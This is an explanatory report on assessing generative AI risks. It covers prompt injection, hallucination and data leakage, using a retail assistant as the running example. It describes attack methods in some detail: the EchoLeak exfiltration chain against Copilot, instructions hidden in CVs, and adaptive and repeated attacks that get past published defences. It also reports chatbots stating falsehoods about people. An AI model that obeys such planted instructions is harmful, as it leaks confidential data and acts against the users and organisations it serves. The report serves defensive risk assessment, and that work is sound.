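# Risk assessment for generative AI systems beyond conventional security testing and privacy review

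## What do security tests and privacy impact assessments check?

A generative AI system is a product built around a model that produces text, images or other content. Assessing its risks means finding out how it could cause harm, how likely each harm is, and how serious it would be. Organisations that release software usually have two routines for this. Security staff test whether an attacker could break in and, where the software handles personal data, privacy staff assess how the processing could affect the people concerned. Both routines predate today's AI products and continue to apply to them, but a generative AI system can pass both and still follow instructions hidden in a letter, invent facts, or disclose confidential information to the wrong person.

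Suppose a retailer puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant reads company documents, including the returns policy, product manuals and past correspondence with customers, and it can send email. When a customer asks about a late refund, the assistant finds the relevant policy, writes an answer and emails a confirmation.

### How the assistant produces an answer

The assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, describes the steps. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists. The model then weighs each token against those around it, which lets it distinguish "park" the verb from "park"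 the place, and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds a token to the text and repeats the calculation.

Training produces this ability. The developer runs the model on a large body of text, measures how far each prediction is from the correct one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, over thousands or millions of rounds. Further training on examples and human preferences steers the model towards useful and acceptable answers. The basic procedure does not check sentences against a record of facts.

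The model's context is all the text it receives for one answer. For the refund question, the context holds the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and a few passages from the returns policy. A search program finds these passages and adds them to the context before the model answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retailer needs RAG because the model's training text probably did not include the current returns policy. The email function also makes the assistant an agent. The model chooses an action and writes it as a request, then ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context.

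The model is therefore only one part of the system, which also includes the document store, the search program, the email tool, any input or output filters, and the people who use it. The same model could do little harm in a product that drafts birthday greetings, because it would have no customer files to disclose and no way to send anything.

Three kinds of failure matter most for an assistant like this one.

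- **Prompt injection** is input that makes a model depart from what the application's developer intended, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the system reads, such as an email or web page. Someone could write a complaint letter with a concealed instruction in it, and the assistant might act on the instruction when it retrieves the letter.
- **Hallucination** is false or unsupported content presented as fact. The assistant might tell a customer about a 60-day return period that the retailer has never offered.
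- **Data leakage through outputs** is the disclosure of personal or confidential data in what the system says or does, without a break-in to the place that holds the data. The assistant might answer one customer with details from another customer's correspondence.

How much any of these should worry the retailer depends on its likelihood and its consequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Its companion volume on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. An invented return period might occur often but cost a few refunds each time, while an email that sends a customer's health complaint to a stranger might be very rare but do lasting damage. NIST acknowledges that some of these risks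 are hard to estimate because generative AI has so many uses, outsiders can seldom see the training data, and the science of measuring AI is immature.

### What a security review looks for

Security work on the assistant can start with threat modelling, before anyone has written code. The *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a software security foundation, reduces most methods to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough.

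Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives a fuller procedure. The team lists its assets, from customer records to customer trust. It then diagrams how data flows between the parts of the system and marks the trust boundaries between areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and the company's private network. Data that crosses a boundary may need checking or blocking. Next, the team checks the diagram for six types of threat, known as STRIDE: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Microsoft warns that this list doesn't replace thinking like an attacker, and tells teams to challenge their own assumptions, such as the assumption that every logged-in user means well.

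Once there is code, developers can scan it and run it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) recommends eleven techniques as a minimum, including threat modelling. A static scanner examines code without executing it. It can find places where a program writes past the memory set aside for it or where a database might run a visitor's typed text as a command (SQL injection), as well as passwords left in the code, and it can often point to the exact line. Scanners are less good at finding faulty login checks and access rules, and nearly all of them raise some false alarms. Testers can also run the program and compare its outputs with expected results, or use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds it huge numbers of generated inputs and watches mainly for crashes. Developers should also check outside libraries against databases of known vulnerabilities.

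For the retailer, these tools would cover the web form, the login page and the code that connects the model to the mail server. They would reveal little about the model itself, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than code a programmer wrote. Black and colleagues acknowledge this by listing machine learning among the kinds of software that need specialised testing beyond the minimum, but they do not discuss that testing further.

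A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's page *CHECK penetration testing* compares it to a health check that finds high blood pressure before it does harm. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers and management first agree on the rules and goals. The testers then map the machines and services they can reach, compare them with lists of known vulnerabilities, and try to exploit what they find, often combining several weaknesses to get further than any one would allow. A successful attack confirms that the vulnerability is real, and the testers then identify safeguards against it. The report typically gives each flaw a severity score.

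Testers of the retailer's system might try to log in as another customer, reach the document store from outside, or take over the mail server. According to the same guide, testing is often narrow because time is short, while a real attacker can take as long as necessary.

### What a data protection impact assessment contains

Privacy reviews start from the people whose data an organisation handles. The main legal model is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly processing that uses new technologies. Three cases always need one: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions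 about them, large-scale processing of especially sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further cases.

The retailer's assistant does not clearly match any of the three. But the list is not exhaustive, and customers do write about their health when a product has hurt them. If the retailer carries out a DPIA, it must include at least four things:

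- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes (which correspondence the assistant reads, and why);
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate (whether the assistant needs past letters at all to answer questions about refunds);
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned (for example, that a stranger learns of a customer's illness);
- the measures planned against those risks, including safeguards and security.

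The retailer must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, ask the affected people or their representatives for their views.

### What these reviews take for granted

Trust boundaries work well when a program can keep instructions apart from data. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix, because developers join their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, and the model only predicts the next token. In one of its examples, a recruiter's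 software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it.

Training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions makes attacks less likely to succeed, as does marking untrusted text as data. David C nonetheless thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises organisations to treat it as a residual risk, one that remains after safeguards are in place. Even if the retailer's diagram shows a sound boundary between the internet and the company network, the retailer's instructions and a stranger's letter are still one sequence of tokens in the model's context.

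Security testers also expect to be able to reproduce a fault and then repair it. The NIST testing guide describes testing as comparing actual with expected behaviour under specified conditions. Black and colleagues recommend keeping test cases that once exposed a bug, since the same cases can later show that the bug is gone. This approach is hard to apply to the assistant. Systems often choose the next token partly at random, so the same refund question may get a correct answer one time and a false one the next. Many wordings would be acceptable, so there is no single expected output to compare with. And when an answer is wrong, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, rewrite the instructions or add a filter, but each of these may make the error rarer without removing it. Ordinary software has some of the same problems. Black and colleagues note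 that failures in programs with several interacting processes may not recur on demand.

A data-flow diagram, like the systematic description in a DPIA, works best when someone can point to where the data is. If a customer's address is in a database table, the retailer can restrict access to that table, log each visit and delete the entry. Data is harder to locate in a model, which may memorise training text, retaining it closely enough to reproduce it. NIST reports that attackers have got LLMs to reveal sensitive information from their training data, and that the risk may extend to data that appeared in only a few training samples. It adds that a model may combine information from different sources to correctly infer personal details that were neither in its training data nor supplied by the user. The diagram can't show where such a detail is stored, because it isn't stored anywhere before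 the model writes it. The retailer's documents do have a known location, but once the search program has copied a passage into the context, the access rules on the original file do not by themselves control who reads the answer.

Review schedules are based on the assumption that a system stays much the same until somebody changes it. The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Penetration testing* requires a test before first release, at least once a year after that, and after any significant architectural change. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the government of New South Wales, does acknowledge that a secure technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. But the assistant's behaviour also depends on the text it receives, so a new letter in the document store can change its answers the same day without any change to the architecture. If the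 retailer rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may also replace it with a newer version.

Conventional security tests and privacy reviews can cover these problems, since neither excludes examining outputs. Microsoft counts machine learning models and their training data among the assets to protect, and a threat-modelling team could list the hostile letter as a threat. Penetration testers could attack the assistant through its chat window if the agreed scope includes it. Article 35 covers risks to rights and freedoms in general, which leaves room for a false statement about a customer. It also requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes, which is a broader trigger than a change of architecture. Barberá likewise offers guidance on LLMs to complement the DPIA, not replace it. However, the general rules do not provide a method, such as how many times to ask the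 same question or what rate of wrong answers is too high.

### NIST's twelve risks

NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for each. The list dates from July 2024 and includes only risks for which NIST saw empirical evidence at the time. The last column below is this report's own comparison of each risk with the usual scope of security tests and privacy impact assessments, and "neither" marks a risk outside both.

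| Risk | What it covers | Review that normally reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Neither |
| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence | Neither, unless it concerns an identifiable person (DPIA) |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Neither |
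| Data privacy | Leakage, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data | DPIA, with security tests for break-ins |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of heavy computing on ecosystems | Neither |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance across groups or languages, overly uniform output | DPIA in part, where the system processes personal data |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, needless aversion, emotional entanglement | Neither |
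| Information integrity | Misinformation and large-scale disinformation | Neither |
| Information security | Help for attackers, and attacks on the system itself | Security tests, for attacks on the system |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Neither, apart from break-ins to steal secrets (security tests) |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material, intimate images without consent | Neither, unless it shows a real person (DPIA) |
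| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted outside data, models and software | Security tests in part |

The list includes hallucination, which NIST calls confabulation. Some commenters had told NIST that "hallucination" wrongly attributes a human trait to a machine. Confabulation falls mostly outside security tests and privacy impact assessments, since an error such as a wrong return period involves neither an intruder nor personal data.

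Unlike the other risks, prompt injection and leakage are already covered by someone's job in the organisation. NIST places prompt injection under information security, which it calls a mature field, though it says conventional practices may need to adapt. Leakage of personal data belongs under data privacy, and a DPIA should at least record the risk. But a written assessment cannot show how often the assistant would disclose one customer's letters to another.

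The list may change. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) page, the agency is revising the parent framework, and the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on 9 November, which focuses on agentic systems such as the email-sending assistant and is open for comment until 18 December.

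## Why is a penetration test not enough for prompt injection, and how is resistance measured?

A penetration test produces a list of weaknesses to repair, and a second test can confirm each repair. This works poorly for prompt injection, because a successful attack shows only that one wording worked on one occasion. If a tester gets the retailer's assistant to act on an instruction hidden in a complaint letter, the retailer can block that wording, but it still won't know how many others would work, or how often. To rate the risk, it needs to measure the success rate of attacks and identify what the assistant could do once an attack has succeeded.

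### Why the flaw outlasts each repair

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C wrote his NCSC article of December 2025 to dissuade the many security specialists who took the attack for a new form of SQL injection. SQL injection belongs to a family of flaws that includes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in other people's browsers, and buffer overflows, in which input overruns its allotted memory and can run as code. In all of these, the machine handles instructions and data differently, but a carelessly written program has mixed them up. The remedy is to enforce the difference, as parameterised queries do for databases and some ARM processors do for memory by tagging each region with its purpose.

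An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In the example of the CV with hidden text, any marks a developer puts around the CV are also tokens, and training the model to favour the recruiter's request does not create a channel that only the recruiter can use.

David C instead compares prompt injection to an older kind of flaw called a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with extensive privileges into acting for them. The retailer's assistant fits this description because it can read other customers' correspondence and send email from the retailer's address, while the person who wrote the hostile letter can do neither. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks nobody can fix it completely. He advises against using an LLM at all where the remaining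 risk would be intolerable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

This argument concerns whether resistance can be guaranteed, and gives little indication of how often attacks succeed. A model could follow a planted instruction once in ten attempts or once in a million and still be confusable in David C's sense. That difference could decide whether the product is acceptable to the retailer.

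One popular defense is to search incoming text for phrases that attackers have used before and block any matches. David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases, and safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches.

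### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, documents and chats. In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, published an attack on it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak as a case in which indirect injection could carry data out of a company with no interaction from the user. The employee only had to keep using Copilot as usual, without clicking a link or opening an attachment.

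The attack depended on a series of components, each of which trusted something it should not have:

1. An email arrived from outside the company, and Copilot's search system treated it as possible material for answers, alongside internal documents.
2. A filter that looks for injected instructions examined the email and let it through.
3. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search system placed the email in the same context as confidential files. The model followed the stranger's instruction and used the confidential material to do so.
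4. A second filter, which removes links to outside addresses from answers, missed the one in this answer.
5. The employee's application contacted that address automatically, and a list of approved destinations allowed the connection because it passed through a Microsoft service.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers before Aim Labs published, and said that it had affected no customers.

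The employee was entitled to read the files, and Copilot was entitled to read them on the employee's behalf, so nobody stole a password or broke an access rule. The last two steps involve faults in a filter and an address list, which penetration testers routinely look for, and Aim Labs worked in much the same way as they do. A conventional test can therefore find a route like EchoLeak, and closing the route is worthwhile. Microsoft's fix stopped the original email from carrying data out, but the third step was still possible, because the model could still follow an instruction in another stranger's email. A retest with the original email would pass without measuring how often a new one would succeed.

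### How a test works

To measure resistance to prompt injection, testers build a simulated workplace where an attack can succeed without hurting anyone. For a retailer, it might contain invented customers, a copy of the document store and a mailbox that sends nothing outside the simulation.

The tester gives the assistant a user task, such as emailing a customer about a late refund, and chooses an attacker's goal, such as getting another customer's home address sent to an outside account. The tester then writes text that serves this goal and plants it where a real outsider could have put it, such as in a complaint letter that the assistant will retrieve. After the assistant carries out the user task, a program inspects the mailbox and records whether the right customer received a correct message about the refund and whether the other customer's address was sent out.

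The tester needs both answers, because an assistant that ignored every document would resist every planted instruction but be useless for refunds. A weak model may also resist an attack only because it isn't capable enough to carry it out, and a separate usefulness score reveals this by being low.

Current tests largely descend from *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues. They simulated four settings (an office workspace, a Slack chat workspace, a bank and a travel agency) with 97 user tasks, and combined the tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases. They defined three measures:

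- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Ordinary code checks the outcomes by comparing the simulated mailbox or bank account with the state it should be in. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge, partly because the planted text might mislead that model too.

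The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when they were not under attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. A separate detector that screened incoming text reduced the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because carrying out an attacker's goal also takes skill. The 2026 results below indicate that later training has weakened that link.

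### Attackers who adapt and try again

An attack success rate depends on the attacks tried as well as on the system. Staff at the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo settings. They reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks with this model in mind, and the best succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. An assessor who tried only the existing attacks would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about seven.

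The staff also added attacker goals with more serious consequences, such as running malicious code, stealing data in bulk and sending tailored phishing emails. They recommended looking at the result for each goal as well as the average, because an average can hide a high attack success rate on the most damaging goal.

Because a model selects tokens partly at random, an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. In their other experiment, the staff tried each attack 25 times instead of once, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

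If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 57%, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 81% of the time, and at least one of 25 almost always. The measured 80% after 25 attempts means that the cases differed: the attack succeeded quickly in many, while about a fifth withstood every attempt. Testers therefore have to measure the rate for repeated attempts, because they can't calculate it from the rate for one. A published rate is hard to use without the number of attempts. A rate "after 15 attempts" usually means the share of test cases in which at least one of the 15 succeeded.

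Attackers can repeat an attempt many times with little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If the planted instruction worked in only 0.5% of them, about five agents would still act on it.

Attackers can also adapt their methods to the defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The defences relied on carefully worded instructions, extra training or filters. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed set of known attacks.

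Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of each defence. Their automated methods tried an attack, observed how the defended system responded, and used the response to improve the next one. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, and the competitors broke all the scenarios they faced.

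It is less clear how strong an attacker the retailer should assume. Adaptive testers often have advantages that a swindler sending a complaint letter lacks, such as thousands of attempts and a view of every response. The swindler may never learn whether the assistant retrieved the letter. An adaptive test can therefore overstate the risk from a casual attacker. But if the retailer rents a widely sold model, a determined attacker can rent the same one and practise in private. The retailer can also make it riskier for attackers to refine an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, since failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

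### Results from 2026

Model developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The vendors are reporting on their own products, though an outside firm ran some of the tests. The table draws on accounts of Anthropic's cards by VentureBeat, The Decoder and the agency Digital Applied (2026), and on accounts of OpenAI's cards by Cross and in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

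| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
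| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
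| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Overall score | 2.87% | Cross |

The four results for Opus 4.6, from February, range from 0% to 78.6%, a spread that a single figure for the model would have hidden. In the restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, nearly one attack in five succeeded on the first attempt.

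NeuralTrust, a security vendor, found a similar gap in OpenAI's June results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had a perfect robustness score of 1.000 on connectors, which link it to outside services, but 0.910 on function calling, in which it requests actions from tools supplied by a developer. The retailer's email function would probably use function calling, so the lower score is more relevant.

Gray Swan, a security firm that sells AI testing, ran the benchmark in the middle rows and developed it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. The results are more independent than those of a vendor's internal test, although developers helped create the benchmark. According to Anthropic, the 37 scenarios come from attacks in public competitions and cover serious outcomes such as stolen or deleted data, compromised systems and unintended payments. Scores have improved quickly. In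 June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Opus 5 then overtook it. In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the benchmark shown here.

An earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 19 scenarios compared models from several companies. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 4.8% for that model after 100 attempts, compared with 75.6% for the most vulnerable of Google's Gemini models at the time. The choice of model made a large difference, at least on these attacks.

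The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which Anthropic ran with the model in its own software. That is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for scenarios that the testers left out.

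#### What the safeguards contribute

The Opus 4.6 rows show results with and without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate on the graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has since added more protections. Many of its products now check the results of tool calls for text that resembles an injected instruction before the model acts on them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, also has a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions before they run. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently.

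That argument is stronger if the two layers fail on different attacks. If each missed 10% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. If both missed exactly the same attacks, 10% would. Testing the layers together measures the combined miss rate, whereas multiplying their separate rates assumes that their failures are unrelated.

A safeguard against one danger can also increase exposure to another. When certain classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can have an older model, Opus 4.8, answer it instead. Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests because users will encounter it. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on the fallback model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded about twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, so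 the fallback had passed some requests to a model that was easier to inject. An assessor who tested only the newer model would have missed the successful attacks.

A company that builds its own agent can't assume it has the model vendor's protections. NeuralTrust points out that OpenAI's safety case for GPT-5.6 relies heavily on controls around the model, which run on OpenAI's servers, and that developers of other agents have to build equivalents. NeuralTrust sells such controls, so it has an interest in saying this, but the retailer should still find out which safeguards were on during the test that produced the rate it is relying on.

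#### How OpenAI tests its models

OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) says the company built the attacker because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests and existing approaches to red teaming did not scale. OpenAI trained the attacker through self-play, in which a system improves by competing repeatedly against an opponent, and rewarded it for finding successful attacks.

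TechRepublic gives results for GPT-5.6 from an August update. Sol, the flagship version, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override instructions that should take priority. Indirect attacks, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in material that a tool supplies, succeeded far more often, at rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the mid-priced Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest.

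For GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT users on 7 October, Cross gives Sol's robustness as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The 2.87% in the table is 100% minus the second score. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the equivalent scores for GPT-6 Luna as 99.79% and 95.80%. These scores suggest that indirect attacks became less successful against Sol between the two generations and more successful against Luna, but the comparison holds only if OpenAI used the same attacks both times.

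The indirect score matters more to the retailer because its assistant reads letters from strangers. The direct score measures resistance to attacks that the retailer's own customers type into the chat window. A company that saw only the 99.99% score could badly underestimate its exposure.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the models, then used the same automated method to test them. A model may become very good at resisting the attacks GPT-Red tends to find but remain weaker against those a person would invent. TechRepublic adds that the percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many attackers try, what they want and what the agent can reach.

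OpenAI has already moved to another model generation and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Figures like these go out of date within months, and a company that switches to a newer model needs to measure its own system again.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The retailer can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit the damage they can do. According to David C, if a model can use a tool, the worst outcome of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. He recommends focusing on safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what the system can do, because they work the same way whatever text reaches the model.

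He borrows a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who writes to the retailer can't open other customers' files or send email in the company's name, so under this rule the assistant can't either while it reads the stranger's letter. The hidden instruction might still sway the model, but the model couldn't carry it out.

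Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version of this in AgentDojo. Before the agent read any untrusted text, it chose the tools that the user's task required, and the system withheld the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The method has two gaps. Sometimes the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read a document. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The refund assistant has the second gap because its job and the attack both require sending email.

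*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a more elaborate design that is meant to close that gap. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts specific facts from them. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks this against fixed rules before every action. For the retailer, a rule could forbid sending one customer's details to an address that came from another person's letter, while still letting the assistant send other email.

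Limiting a system's permissions offers less protection when the attacker wants to change its answer. The candidate who hides text in a CV to get a higher score can succeed even if the recruiter's software has no email tool or database access. CaMeL has the same limit. It controls which actions the system takes and where data flows, but malicious text in a document can still distort a summary of that document. The recruiter would need another way to check scores, perhaps by having a person read the CVs.

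Another option is to let the agent keep its tools but have it ask the user before a risky step. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI had come to treat prompt injection like the social engineering of human employees. OpenAI said in March that sophisticated attacks succeeded about half the time before its countermeasures took effect. ChatGPT can then block a suspicious data transfer or ask the user to confirm it. Confirmation works only if people read the requests, and someone who sees dozens a day may start approving them by habit.

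All of these limits make an agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. Somebody also has to write its rules and keep them up to date, and it works badly when a user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a manager's email listing the day's errands. The retailer could use a much cruder rule that lets its assistant send email only to the address on the customer's account. An injected letter could then no longer make the assistant email that customer's details to a stranger, but the assistant couldn't forward a damage claim to the courier either, so a member of staff would have to do it.

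## How is the risk of hallucination assessed?

An assistant that resists every planted instruction can still mislead a customer who asks an ordinary question. In 2022 a traveller, Jake Moffatt, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not establish whether the chatbot used an LLM, but the retailer could face a similar claim if its assistant promised a 60-day return period.

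Neither a penetration test nor a privacy review would normally have caught this error, since it involved no intruder and no personal data.

### False statements about people

The privacy review becomes relevant when a hallucinated statement is about a person. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI on this ground.

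In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI admitted that it could not correct such errors and said that factual accuracy in LLMs was still a subject of research. The complaint then went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its main EU establishment there. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending 19 months after filing.

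The other complaint concerns a much more damaging error. Fortune (2025) reported that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, of Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb (2025) filed the complaint with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, and wants OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust its model. The Irish commission has since become the lead authority here too. noyb lists the case as pending after a year and eight months.

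Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for a series of breaches. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, reports that these included a breach of the accuracy principle, because ChatGPT's answers about individuals were often incorrect. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes the court's reasoning and describes the fine as the only one imposed under the GDPR on the launch of a generative AI product. The retailer's DPIA should therefore cover false statements about customers, but these cases have not yet settled how accurate a model has to be.

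### Why models produce false statements

Dates of birth cause so many errors for a statistical reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, the model would learn some things much better than others. It would learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular person's birthday can rely only on the usual form of such sentences, and a wrong date fits that form as well as the right one.

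Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model can serve as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They imagine testing this sorter on an even mix of true statements and random errors, and prove that the model's own writing must contain errors at a rate of at least

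2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies in the text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

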